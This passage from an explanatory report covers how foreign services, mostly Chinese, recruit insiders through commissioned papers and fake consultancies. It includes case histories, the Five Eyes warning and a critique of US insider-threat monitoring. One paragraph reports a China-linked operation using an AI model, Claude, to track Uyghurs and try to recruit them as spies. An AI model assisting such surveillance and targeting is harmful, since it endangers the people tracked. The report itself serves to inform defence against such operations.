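Other interviewers spoke to even fewer spies. Charney, the psychiatrist who later criticised MICE with Irvin, interviewed three who had wanted money: Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan. He concluded that the deeper motive is usually an intolerable sense of having failed. Aldrich Ames similarly told an interviewer that he had wanted the money less for what it could buy than to show that "Rick Ames was not a failure".

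The idea is plausible and would help explain why some people with manageable debts take such serious risks. But Ames gave his explanation after his arrest, when he may have found it easier to accept wounded pride as his motive than greed. Herbig warns that captured spies tend to judge their past intentions generously, and prefers evidence from the time of the crime when it exists.

Walter Kendall Myers, Gwendolyn's husband, talked about spying differently before and after his arrest. Before it, he told an undercover FBI agent posing as a Cuban that he had been thinking it would be fun to start again. At their sentencing, the couple spoke of sharing the ideals of the Cuban revolution. Both statements may be true, since the Myerses took no money and clearly admired Fidel Castro. An interviewer who met Myers only in prison might have heard about the ideals but not that he thought spying was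 fun.

Christopher Boyce was 22 and working for the defence contractor TRW when he began stealing documents for a friend to sell to the Soviets. In 1985, eight years into a 40-year sentence, he told a Senate subcommittee that the company's security briefings had made spying sound like a James Bond adventure. His own experience had been one of fear every morning and depression. Boyce may have hoped to make a good impression on the senators, but he had a practical complaint, which was that the briefings he attended while spying had almost nothing in common with what he was going through.

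One tempting use of all this research is to draw up a profile. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80 per cent of known spies had shown at least one kind of behaviour that American clearance guidelines treat as a concern, such as heavy drinking or financial irresponsibility. A quarter had been through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began. (A later model of insider harm, the critical pathway, also gives such stresses an important place.)

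Like MICE, these findings can't be used to identify a spy. The Defense Department had about 2.1 million cleared people in 2000, and known cases suggest that about two Americans a year began spying in the 1990s. If only one in 20 of those cleared people had a drinking or money problem, that would be 105,000 people. They might well need help, but almost none of them would be spies. Herbig and Wiskoff say there is no typical spy and decline to produce a profile.

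### Cases that never became public

For many years, the authorities also decided which spies the public would hear about. Under a secret 1954 agreement, the CIA alone judged whether to refer employees suspected of crimes, including espionage, to the Justice Department. Officials generally preferred to remove a spy quietly, because a trial could expose secrets and embarrass the agency. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976, and the Carter administration began to prosecute spies. Laws passed in 1978 and 1980 made it easier to obtain wiretaps against suspected spies and to protect classified evidence in court.

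Arrests then rose sharply, to 62 in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff consider the change of policy the main reason spying appears to rise and fall over the decades, although they also credit better surveillance and more investigators. The eleven arrests of 1985, which prompted these studies, were thus partly a result of the government's new willingness to prosecute. The 1980s also account for three-quarters of the people stopped at their first attempt. Many were young servicemen hoping for quick money, and they raised the count of volunteers.

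More recent cases are missing because it can take decades to find a successful spy. The FBI arrested Ben-Ami Kadish, a retired Army engineer, in 2008 for passing documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985. He pleaded guilty, and PERSEREC added him to a group that had long seemed complete. Herbig finds it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the first group to 18 per cent in the last. Some of that fall may be real, but someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, when the data stop. The data also omit anyone who began in the 1990s and was never caught, and the spies who last longest are probably those with competent handlers.

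The database also covers only American citizens. It leaves out Kuo's courier, Yu Xin Kang, who pleaded guilty in the same case, because she was a Chinese national. British, German or Taiwanese contractors might be recruited in quite different ways. Only a handful of the latest group first made contact over the internet, so the figures are of little use for understanding approaches through online job advertisements.

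## 2004 to 2026: paid reports and online recruiters

In October 2004 Glenn Duffie Shriver, a young American living in Shanghai after college, answered an English-language advertisement offering to pay people with a background in East Asian studies to write a political paper. A woman who called herself Amanda contacted him, met him several times and paid him $120 for a paper on U.S.-China relations over North Korea and Taiwan. The Washington Examiner's *Mr. Wu and Mr. Tang* quotes this account from the statement of facts in his criminal case.

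Zakharov had bought harmless research two decades earlier, when he paid a New York student for unclassified library material. But a recruiter can learn more from a commissioned paper than from a microfiche. The paper shows whether the writer can meet a deadline, how well he understands the subject and perhaps whom he knows.

Recruiters kept commissioning papers for the next 20 years, and they changed how they found writers. Shriver met Amanda in person, but by 2022 a soldier in the United States could get his first assignment through a freelance website.

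### Glenn Duffie Shriver, 2004 to 2010

A few months after paying Shriver, Amanda told him that his paper was good and asked whether he would like to meet some other people. She eventually introduced him to "Mr. Wu" and "Mr. Tang". According to the Justice Department's *Michigan Man Sentenced 48 Months for Attempting to Spy*, Shriver learned that he was dealing with three Chinese intelligence officers.

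Shriver had no restricted material to give the officers, so they asked him to go back to the United States and apply for jobs in intelligence or law enforcement. This request took the relationship beyond public material. Shriver later admitted he had known the aim was to get access to classified information and sell it to the officers.

He failed the Foreign Service examination twice, then applied to the CIA's clandestine service. Between 2005 and 2010 the officers gave him more than $70,000 in three payments for what they called his "friendship". One of these, in 2007, was $40,000 for applying to the CIA, more than 300 times what Amanda had paid for the paper.

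In December 2009 the CIA told Shriver to report to Washington in May 2010 to complete the hiring process. On the agency's questionnaire, he had denied any contact with a foreign government in the past seven years, although he had met the officers about 20 times. The Washington Examiner suggested that the CIA's screening might have exposed him, but said the court documents did not make this clear. He never obtained any of the jobs. In October 2010 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to provide national defence information, and he received 48 months in prison. In the Justice Department's *Michigan Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Spy*, an FBI official says Shriver did not realise that China had created the friendship to use him.

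### Kevin Mallory, 2017

Kevin Mallory had worked for the CIA as a covert case officer and for the Defense Intelligence Agency. His top-secret clearance ended in 2012. By early 2017 his consulting business was failing, and prosecutors said he was in danger of losing his $900,000 house, as NDTV reported. In February a recruiter for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences contacted him on LinkedIn.

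The academy is a large and well-known think tank, so he would have learned little by checking that it existed. The affidavit that supported the arrest, *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory* (Green, 2017), gives the FBI's view that the Shanghai branch of China's Ministry of State Security used the academy's staff to spot and assess people. The branch's officers also claimed to work at the academy.

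After some telephone interviews, the recruiter introduced Mallory to a client, Michael Yang, and Mallory visited Yang in Shanghai in March and April. Mallory told the FBI that he wrote two short, unclassified papers on American policy, and received $10,000 in March and $15,000 in April. He said that this was his daily rate plus expenses. He had drawn on open sources and his own knowledge, which may have been hard to separate, since a former intelligence officer who quotes only newspapers still knows which of their stories are right.

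Yang also gave him a phone for secure messages. On 1 May, Mallory was already writing to Yang about how to send a document. On 3 May, Yang had two documents and wrote, "I suggest you send all". Mallory replied that he had crossed out a top-secret marking. The move to restricted material had therefore happened by 1 May, less than three months after the first contact, but the messages quoted in the affidavit don't include a first request for secrets or show which man proposed the move. Mallory was a willing partner by then. On 5 May he told Yang, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid."

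American customs officers had searched him on 21 April when he returned from Shanghai. He had declared that he was carrying no more than $10,000, but they found $16,500 in his bags. He then asked a former colleague to arrange a meeting with a US government agency, and on 12 May he told the agency that he believed his Shanghai contacts were intelligence officers. On 24 May he showed the phone to the FBI, thinking it had deleted his earlier messages, but some of them appeared on the screen.

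Mallory's defence was that he had been running his own sting to expose Chinese methods. He had some support for this, since he had contacted former colleagues in March, before the customs search, and asked them to put him in touch with a particular department. But he told the FBI he had passed on only the two papers. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, agents later found a hidden memory card at his home containing eight classified documents. At trial, prosecutors played a recording of him in jail asking his family to look for it.

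A jury convicted Mallory in June 2018. The judge later acquitted him of delivering and attempting to deliver defence information because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. His convictions for conspiracy and false statements stood, and he received a 20-year sentence. An appeal court upheld the outcome in July 2022, according to The Federal Docket's *United States v. Mallory* (2022).

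### Jun Wei Yeo, 2015 to 2019

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who also used the name Dickson, was recruited and later began recruiting others. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Jun Wei Yeo* is a statement of facts that Yeo and the prosecutors agreed on, so it shows the online method from the recruiter's side.

In 2015 Yeo, a doctoral student in public policy, gave a talk in Beijing on the politics of Southeast Asia. People who said they represented Chinese think tanks then offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One asked him to sign a contract with the Chinese army. He refused, but kept working for that man and the others. They wanted nonpublic information, which they called "scuttlebutt", at first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States.

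Yeo found Americans on a professional networking site by looking for job descriptions that suggested useful access. Once he had contacted a few, the site's algorithm began recommending similar people, which helped him find more potential recruits. He checked its suggestions almost every day and told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

In 2018 one of the operatives told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the name of a prominent American firm. He said he received more than 400 résumés, 90 per cent of them from military and government personnel with security clearances, and passed on those he thought would interest the operatives. Even applicants who never heard back may have told a foreign intelligence service where they worked and what they worked on.

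The statement describes three people who wrote for him, without naming them:

- A civilian on the Air Force's F-35B programme, whom Yeo contacted in about 2015, told him about his money troubles. He wrote a report and supplied information on what Japan's purchase of F-35s would mean for the region.
- An Army officer at the Pentagon answered the false job advertisement. He told Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. He wrote about how an American withdrawal would affect China, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 into the account of the officer's wife.
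- A State Department employee, unhappy at work and short of money, wrote about a serving member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000. He worried that he would lose his pension if the department found out.

Yeo told them that the reports were for clients in Asia. The operatives had advised him to find out whether people were dissatisfied at work, had financial troubles or had children to support. The CIA had warned officials about similar questions in 1966, but Yeo could start with a stranger's employment history.

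An operative told Yeo to recruit the Army officer to provide classified information, and offered more money if the officer became a permanent source. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019 to ask him and to reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. Before he could do either, law enforcement stopped him at the airport, questioned him and eventually arrested him. Yeo pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as a foreign government's agent without notifying the Attorney General, and was sentenced to 14 months in prison (Justice Department, *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*).

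### Korbein Schultz, 2022 to 2024

Korbein Schultz was an Army intelligence analyst with a top-secret clearance. Soon after he received it, a person claiming to represent a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work platform, according to the Justice Department. The dates below come from the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), which calls this person Conspirator A. Schultz later pleaded guilty to every charge in the indictment.

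| Date in 2022 | What happened | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | The contact asks what the war in Ukraine could teach the United States about defending Taiwan | |
| 6 July | Schultz submits a draft | $200 |
| 8 July | Schultz says he would like a long-term partnership | |
| 12 July | The contact asks for documents that are not open source, and says public material will earn less | |
| 26–27 July | The contact asks about the HIMARS rocket launcher and offers more for "internal-only" material | |
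| 2 August | The contact asks for exclusive material on hypersonic equipment, military studies and exercises, preferably classified | |
| 8 August | Schultz has by now sent material on a rescue helicopter and the F-22A fighter | about $1,768 |
| 19 August | Schultz has downloaded about 23 more documents three days earlier | about $3,015 |
| 7 September | The contact has asked for weapons manuals | about $3,500 |
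| 27–28 September | The contact suggests a third partner, and Schultz mentions a friend | |

The request on 12 July was the first to go beyond public material, and it came 17 days after the first assignment and six days after the first payment. Zakharov had waited more than two and a half years before asking his student for anything from an employer, but the student had no employer to ask about. Schultz already had access when the contact found him, and Schultz had just offered a long-term partnership.

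The contact also told Schultz that documents marked as controlled but unclassified would usually bring $1,000 each, and that the classification level was the most important factor in the price. An ordinary consulting client might pay more for a better analysis, but would have little reason to pay more for a document just because Schultz was forbidden to share it.

In February 2023 Schultz signed a memorandum acknowledging that he had to report any such approach within 24 hours. By then he had been sending documents for about seven months. His job included teaching his unit how to handle classified and controlled information, so ignorance of the rules does little to explain his conduct.

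Schultz and the contact also discussed recruiting his friend, another Army analyst, who worked for the military command responsible for the region around China and had better access to classified material than Schultz did. They agreed to do this in a "nice and slow fashion".

Authorities arrested him in March 2024. He had sent at least 92 sensitive documents and received about $42,000. WBBJ's *US Army soldier indicted and accused of selling sensitive military information* reports that the money came in at least 14 payments. The Justice Department's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy* describes the documents as restricted but unclassified. He still faced charges of conspiracy, illegal export and bribery, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 84 months in prison.

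Whom Schultz was working for is less certain. Task & Purpose's *Soldier charged with selling secrets* notes that the indictment does not name the contact's country. The Justice Department says Schultz believed the contact was affiliated with the Chinese government. That belief shows what he was willing to do but does not identify a particular service.

### The sequence in the Five Eyes alert

By June 2026 the Five Eyes agencies considered this kind of approach common enough to publish a bulletin describing its stages. In the FBI's edition, the approach begins with an advertisement for a foreign-policy or defence analyst on a site such as LinkedIn, Indeed or Upwork. The supposed employer is a cover company that claims to be outside China. Recruiters rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information.

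They then ask the candidate for a trial report, perhaps on China's relations with another country, defence in the Indo-Pacific or international trade. Any interview is virtual. The recruiter hides his identity and may ask about contacts in government. He may ask military applicants about their role, their unit's activities, and their base or ship. These questions could seem like an employer's interest in relevant experience.

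After the trial report, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information for the next one. At some point the conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging app. Recruits receive from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, and recruiters offer more for more sensitive material. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never met.

Schultz's experience closely matches the alert, including the $200 and the later move to a foreign messaging application. Yeo's payments also fall within the range. Mallory's $25,000 is not directly comparable because it covered travel and several days' consulting, and his recruiters wanted to meet him in China. Shriver's case resembles the alert only at the start. His recruiters spent five years trying to get him a job with access, which would make little sense if several hundred people who already had clearances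 were likely to answer an advertisement.

According to the bulletin, such work has led to prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked clearances, but it gives no names or totals. The agencies blame military intelligence in the bulletin, but the FBI connected the academy in Mallory's case to the civilian Ministry of State Security, and MI5 names the same ministry in the British cases below. More than one Chinese service probably uses commissioned reports, and a target has no obvious way to tell which one is paying.

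### How many approaches, and who is behind them

On 18 November 2025, MI5 warned members of Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. MI5 said the profiles were conducting "outreach at scale" for China's Ministry of State Security (Hui, 2025, *Chinese spies are trying to reach UK lawmakers via LinkedIn, MI5 warns*). The Chinese Embassy in London called the allegations a fabrication and warned Britain against further undermining relations between the two countries.

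The scale described here is not based on a count. The newspaper report *How Chinese spies seek state secrets with LinkedIn ‘headhunters’* quotes Luke de Pulford, who directs an international alliance of legislators concerned with China, as saying that "tens of thousands of messages" go out. He doesn't say how he reached that estimate. Qiu's profile had more than 500 connections, but a connection shows only that somebody accepted an invitation, not that they wrote a report or even replied to a message.

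According to the same article, MI5 thinks headhunters living in China make the first contact, then refer anyone promising to an intelligence officer who poses as a manager or client. The officer commissions a first report, and further tasks follow. The headhunter may therefore know very little about what the officer will eventually request. Some of the companies involved are real. MI5 said the ministry would pay generously for "seemingly low-level information", and that it cultivated parliamentary staff, economists and think-tank employees partly to reach the politicians they knew.

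Yeo's account suggests that a recruiter may need hundreds of contacts to get one report. He said that 90 per cent of the 400 résumés he received, or 360, came from people with clearances, but the court statement describes only one of them writing a report. The figure is his own, and others may have written reports too. Still, an advertisement costs so little that one useful reply in several hundred would be worth having.

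In 2025, Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security think tank, examined a group of consultancies and recruitment firms that were seeking laid-off American officials. The Japan Times (2025) reports that four firms were allegedly involved, and that some had overlapping websites, a shared server or other digital links. Lesser said the targets included AI researchers as well as former officials. According to ASIS International's *DOGE Danger*, FDD found that the Chinese company Smiao Intelligence had created the four firms' websites.

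Such links are decent evidence that sites belong to the same network, although unrelated sites can share a server and a web designer can work for clients he knows little about. They don't show that an intelligence service runs the sites. Lesser inferred that from the network's tactics, and Computer Weekly's *Chinese cyber spooks lure laid-off US government workers* quotes him as saying they "closely resemble" earlier Chinese intelligence operations. The inference is reasonable, since Yeo's false consultancy had worked in much the same way, but a fraudster collecting personal data could also copy the format.

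While investigating the Smiao sites, the researchers found another firm, Foresight and Strategy Consulting. In May 2025 it had advertised for a remote analyst with at least three years' experience in policy research, preferably in government or an international organisation. *FDD Uncovers Likely Chinese Intelligence Operation* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), calls the firm and the job bogus and "likely" part of a Chinese operation. The advertised pay was upwards of $8,500 a month, and the wider group of sites dated back to 2021, according to Government Executive's *Suspected Chinese operation aims to recruit former feds with job postings* (2025). FDD's 2025 investigation found "dozens" of linked domains, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026). One group can register many domains cheaply, so the count doesn't measure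 how many recruiters or recruits there were.

American authorities have a firmer claim about a smaller set of websites. They announced the seizure of 13 sites for fake consulting companies, which International Business Times UK's *FBI Reveals China's Exploitation of Trump's Federal Layoffs* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026. According to the Justice Department's account of the affidavit behind the seizures, the conspirators began creating the sites in November 2023 and used invented personas and real people's stolen identities. Investigators, unlike a think tank, can compel companies to hand over account records. But a judge approving a seizure needs to find only probable cause and does not hear from the people who ran the sites, and the link to Chinese intelligence remains an allegation.

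Those sites appeared more than a year before the mass federal layoffs of 2025. The layoffs then gave the recruiters more people to approach, many of them worried about money.

Seizing websites may not slow online recruitment for long. Lesser and Overell (2026) cite Doppelganger, a Russian influence operation whose operators replaced disrupted websites in less than 24 hours. A false consultancy may take a little longer to rebuild, because it needs job postings and plausible staff. Lesser and Crehan (2026) call disruption necessary but not sufficient, and also want the government to keep briefing former officials and think-tank analysts. Lesser (2026) notes that some recruits believe the consultant is real. Former officials are especially exposed, since they may no longer have a security office that sends them warnings.

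### Recruiting by other states

Chinese cases dominate the recent public record of paid reports, partly because of what American and British authorities have chosen to investigate and announce. Other states also obtain information from contractors. Peter Williams, an Australian who was general manager of an American defence contractor, sold a Russian broker components of his employer's cyber-exploits, which are tools for breaking into computer systems. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he must forfeit $1.3 million. His conviction does not establish that a Russian service recruited him.

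Western services have meanwhile begun to appeal publicly for volunteers. *Poking the Bear*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes three CIA campaigns aimed at Russians since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The third used a video about a fictional Russian military intelligence officer who decides to contact the agency for his son's future. In July 2023 the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, invited Russians who were "silently appalled" by the war to get in touch.

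A Russian official who replies to these appeals knows he is contacting a foreign intelligence service, whereas the people who wrote for Yeo thought they were working for clients in Asia. This openness answers the ethical objection that cultivation deceives people, but not the objection that the official could go to prison. The channel used for contact can also be risky. A security researcher exploited flaws in the CIA's Telegram channel to send users to his own website, and a hostile service might have done the same with worse intentions.

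The CIA called the first two campaigns extremely successful because people had viewed them more than 2.1 million times. The viewers must have included journalists, curious members of the public and Russian security officers, so the figure is weak evidence of recruitment. RUSI says it is not yet clear whether the videos have produced any important agents, but suggests they may at least make Russian services more suspicious of their own staff. The Kremlin's spokesman mocked the CIA for posting on X, which Russia blocks, when a Russian network was much more popular.

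China warns its citizens about similar methods. Lily Kuo describes in Quartz state media reports that an "unnamed foreign country" was recruiting spies at Chinese universities and through blogs and social media, including people as young as 16. The reports seemed to be a response to a short FBI film about Shriver. Because they did not name the country, they were hard to check or deny. But it is plausible that foreign services approach Chinese students online, given how openly the CIA now addresses Russians.

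### Recruiters' use of AI

The first visible uses of AI in these operations were fairly mundane, but they made it easier to invent a recruiter with a face and opinions. According to the Justice Department, the 13 seized websites used AI-generated photographs. The images on Amanda Qiu's profile also appeared to be AI-generated, and one showed a book with its cover printed across the middle pages. Some of her posts still contained the words "suggested hashtags", apparently left over from a chatbot's answer.

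In a report published in September 2026, the AI company Anthropic found that a China-linked operation had used Anthropic's model Claude to track Uyghurs who had joined the Syrian army and to try to recruit them as spies, according to Timothy Frudd in The Epoch Times. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-western China. If the finding is right, AI helped with at least two stages of the recruitment cycle, spotting people and approaching them.

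The Epoch Times is not a neutral outlet on this subject, since its sister company NTD was, according to Frudd, among the targets of other surveillance that Anthropic described. An AI company can see what users ask its model to do, but it may have more trouble learning who employs them or what happens after the conversation ends. Frudd does not say that any of the Uyghurs agreed, or that Claude made the approaches more persuasive than a human recruiter would have.

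## 2011 to 2026: insider-risk programmes and the limits of monitoring

American agencies now run formal programmes to catch insiders who pass on secrets. They built these programmes largely in response to leaks by Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden. No court has found that either worked for a foreign service. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. A court martial convicted her of espionage offences in 2013 but acquitted her of aiding the enemy. Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents in 2013. Prosecutors have charged him under the Espionage Act, but he has never stood trial, and he says he acted in the public interest.

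Manning and Snowden both copied huge amounts of material from classified networks, and monitoring software has a fair chance of noticing copying on that scale. An insider whom a handler has cultivated for months may copy very little, or may write everything down from memory at home.

### From the 2011 order to the contractor rule

On 7 October 2011, President Obama put into effect new arrangements for protecting classified networks, which the White House said had been proposed by a committee formed after the WikiLeaks disclosures. His order, printed in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011), required agencies that used such networks to appoint a senior official, start a programme to detect and prevent insider threats, and assess their own compliance. It covered contractors who used the networks, and barred the programmes from trying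 to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

A task force wrote minimum standards, which the president issued on 21 November 2012. Agencies had 180 days, until 20 May 2013, to set up a programme. The first newspaper stories based on Snowden's documents appeared just over two weeks after that deadline. Few people had noticed Obama's executive order when he signed it, according to FedSmith's *Federal Employees and the Insider Threat to National Security* (2013), but that summer many articles discussed it, amid a wider argument about privacy and the treatment of whistleblowers.

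A rule of May 2016 required companies with access to classified information to start their own insider-threat programmes. National Law Review's *Insider Threat Programs* says that large data thefts such as Snowden's apparently prompted the rule. *Insider Threat*, published by DCSA, the agency that inspects these companies, connects it with the Washington Navy Yard shooting of September 2013, in which Aaron Alexis, a subcontractor's employee, killed 12 people. Both may have contributed. Alexis was not a spy, and a programme meant to prevent shootings as well as leaks will tend to look for anger and distress. A contented person writing reports for pay may not show either.

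### What a programme must contain

The 2012 standards, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), require each agency to have:

- a senior official in charge, who must consult lawyers and civil-liberties staff;
- a central team with access to records from across the agency, including foreign-contact reports, polygraph results, financial disclosures, travel, payroll, disciplinary files and print logs;
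- the ability to monitor what people do on every classified network, and a signed acknowledgement from each cleared employee that the agency may monitor them and use the results against them;
- training within 30 days of starting work and every year afterwards, which must cover how adversaries recruit insiders;
- procedures for looking into a concern, recording what was done and referring serious cases to investigators.

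The central team is the most important of these. Before it existed, a supervisor might know about an employee's outbursts, the security office about his unreported travel and IT staff about his late-night printing, without any of them knowing the rest.

The requirements for contractors were lighter. The Defense Security Service's *Industrial Security Letter 2016-02* (2016) required each company to have a written plan by 30 November 2016 and to certify for itself that the plan was in place. The programme's senior official could also be the company's ordinary security officer, as might happen in a small firm. The company had to monitor activity on its classified systems and report credible concerns about cleared employees to the government. These duties became part of a federal rule in February 2021, according to NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* still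 required companies to maintain a programme in July 2026.

Many agencies took much longer than 180 days. The task force began work in late 2017 on a guide for more advanced programmes, and had to explain why it was issuing one while many agencies were still working to fully meet the minimum standards.

The rules also miss many people with partial access. They require monitoring only on classified networks and training only for cleared employees, so a contractor who edits unclassified procurement papers could fall outside both requirements. INSA's *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025) describes a similar gap at small companies and universities that develop sensitive technology without handling classified information. INSA wants the government to publish a security manual for them and help pay for the changes.

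### The critical pathway

A team with all these records still has to decide what to look for, and many American programmes use a model called the critical pathway. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which Shaw and Sellers published in the CIA's journal in 2015, describes four factors that build up, roughly in sequence, before an insider does serious harm.

*Predispositions* exist before a person takes the job. They include psychiatric or drinking problems, difficulty getting along with people, earlier rule-breaking, and ties to people with hostile interests. For example, the Navy spy John Walker had burgled a petrol station in 1955, and a judge let him choose between jail and enlistment.

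Personal, professional or financial *stressors* then put pressure on that person. Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian later convicted of espionage, said that his mother died suddenly and that about a year later his wife learned she had cancer. He did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

*Concerning behaviour* is what colleagues can see, such as lateness, rows, security violations or unreported foreign travel. Robert Hanssen broke into his supervisor's computer.

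The last factor is *poor organisational response*. Managers may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or make it worse. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and several years later he hacked the company. He said his motive was the rude and angry way security staff had treated him.

Shaw and Sellers add that very few employees show all four factors, and that a good manager or other help can take someone off the path. This makes the model more useful than a list of motives such as MICE, because employers can use it to help people as well as catch them.

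The evidence for it comes mostly from people who did harm. In a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had problems with alcohol. In a separate analysis, 92 per cent of insiders had experienced at least one bad event at work before they gave restricted information to a foreign government, and 78 per cent had experienced one before they contacted a foreign government. A third finding was that 80 per cent of insiders who misused their organisation's computers had already come to its attention.

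Like the Project Slammer interviews, these figures have no comparison group. A bad event could be a poor review, a quarrel or a stressful office, and most people who stay in a job for a few years could probably report one. Nine of the 24 spies also said they drank more while spying, so some of the drinking may have been a result of espionage rather than a cause. Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

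Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes two tools that turn the critical pathway model into a score. One takes about two hours per person and the other about 20 minutes. Different analysts reach similar scores with the longer tool, and the shorter one gives similar results. This shows that the scores are consistent, but not that they identify future spies. Shaw calls the model a useful heuristic.

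### Why a cultivated agent may show few signs

Shaw and Sellers also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This is hard to reconcile with gradual escalation. The contractor with the $400 report need not be angry, drunk or disloyal. She may answer the client's next question just because he has been pleasant and pays on time.

A handler may remove some of the warning signs. Payments can settle a debt before the security office notices it, and a friendly contact gives a lonely or underrated employee someone to talk to. The handler also wants the agent to keep the job, so he has reason to encourage punctuality and good work.

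The model still has some use in these cases. The three Americans who wrote for Jun Wei Yeo were short of money, unhappy at work or traumatised by war, all of which count as stressors. They told Yeo about these troubles, but their employers may not have known. Shaw and Sellers suggest that case officers could use the same scores to judge whether a prospective agent is likely to accept. An agency's file of employees' debts, disputes and polygraph results would therefore be very valuable to a foreign service.

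Shaw has since added immaturity to the predispositions, dividing it into naivety and gullibility. This comes closer to describing someone a recruiter has deceived, but immaturity is hard for an employer to measure, and almost anyone might look gullible after a good enough deception.

### Two recruits among 10,000

Because spies are rare, a profile is of little use and even a very accurate test is limited. Suppose a foreign service has recruited two of an organisation's 10,000 employees, and a test catches 95 per cent of recruits but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are illustrative, and the test is better than any that Shaw and Sellers describe.

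| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Not recruited | 100 | 9,898 | 9,998 |

The test produces about 102 alarms, of which about two are genuine, so the chance that a flagged person is a recruit is a little under 2 per cent (1.9 ÷ 101.9). For half the alarms to be genuine, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 5,300.

A second test would help much more if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, 1.8 recruits and one innocent person would still be flagged, so almost two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be genuine. In practice the errors will overlap. Somebody going through a divorce may have new debts, come in late and print personal documents at night, and so set off three alarms for one innocent reason.

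The test is still useful to an investigator, because about one in 54 of the employees it flags is a recruit, compared with one in 5,000 of all employees. The effect on the other 100 people flagged, who have done nothing wrong, depends on the response. A discreet check on whether they had a good reason to open a file would do them little harm, but suspending their clearances could do them serious harm.

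### What detection systems have achieved

Researchers rarely have data on real recruited agents, so they generally test detection software on people playing the part or on simulated employees.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to working conditions. The researchers used records of computer use by about 5,500 employees of a real company, into which a separate team inserted invented misconduct. At its best, the detection system ranked a day containing misconduct above an innocent one about 98 per cent of the time. Malicious days were up to 65 times as common among the 50 it ranked highest as in the data overall. That is a considerable success, but if only two days in 10,000 were malicious, a 65-fold increase would still leave about 99 per cent of the top-ranked days innocent.

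In *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017) tested their models on data from a simulated organisation. On average, their best model scored malicious events as more unusual than about 95.5 per cent of the activity it analysed. In a workforce of 10,000, the remaining 4.5 per cent would be about 450 people. In one scenario written for this family of simulated data, an employee starts working after hours, copies files to a removable drive and uploads them to WikiLeaks. A system that detects this behaviour could still miss a contractor who answers a client's questions over an encrypted app on her own phone.

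An older project for American intelligence agencies, *Analysis and Detection of Malicious Insiders*, used an operational network and three kinds of human insider: an analyst, an application administrator and a system administrator. Such a test can show that a method can work, but it includes too few kinds of insider to establish how often the method would fail in a large agency.

Agencies have gone ahead anyway. West Point (2021) describes an Army centre that uses AI and machine learning to find patterns in soldiers' behaviour, but gives no results. Baweja, Barr and Murphy (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation*, consider similar tools for nuclear facilities. They expect AI to help by monitoring continuously and applying the same criteria to everyone, but warn of privacy and fairness problems and of new ways for an attacker to get in. They also name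 the scarcity of data as a difficulty. A more capable model might interpret an employee's messages better than older software, but developers would still have very few real cases against which to check its output.

### The case for monitoring, and its costs

Defenders of monitoring argue first that it deters people, which doesn't require predicting who will spy. An employee who sees a warning on the screen every morning may decide not to copy a file. Deterrence is plausible but almost impossible to measure, because there is no case to count when someone is deterred.

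They also argue that monitoring shortens an agent's career. Spies' careers do seem to have become shorter in Herbig's data, and a quarter of her latest group never passed anything on. Monitoring may partly explain this, but undercover FBI agents caught several of these people, and the data end before many of the programmes were fully working.

The best argument for monitoring is that records help once investigators have a reason to suspect somebody. In December 2013 officials told the New York Times that they might never know everything Snowden had taken, partly because his workplace in Hawaii lacked up-to-date monitoring software. In the Schultz case, by contrast, the indictment gives the rough number of documents he downloaded and the day he did it. The base-rate problem is much less serious when investigators are checking one suspect instead of searching through 10,000 people.

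The harm falls mainly on people who have done nothing wrong. Shaw and Sellers list gender identity disorder among Manning's predispositions. Under travel history, they mention the summers that Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, spent with her family in Puerto Rico, a US territory, and her father's support for its independence. A security officer who followed these examples could suspect colleagues because of their identity or a parent's lawful politics.

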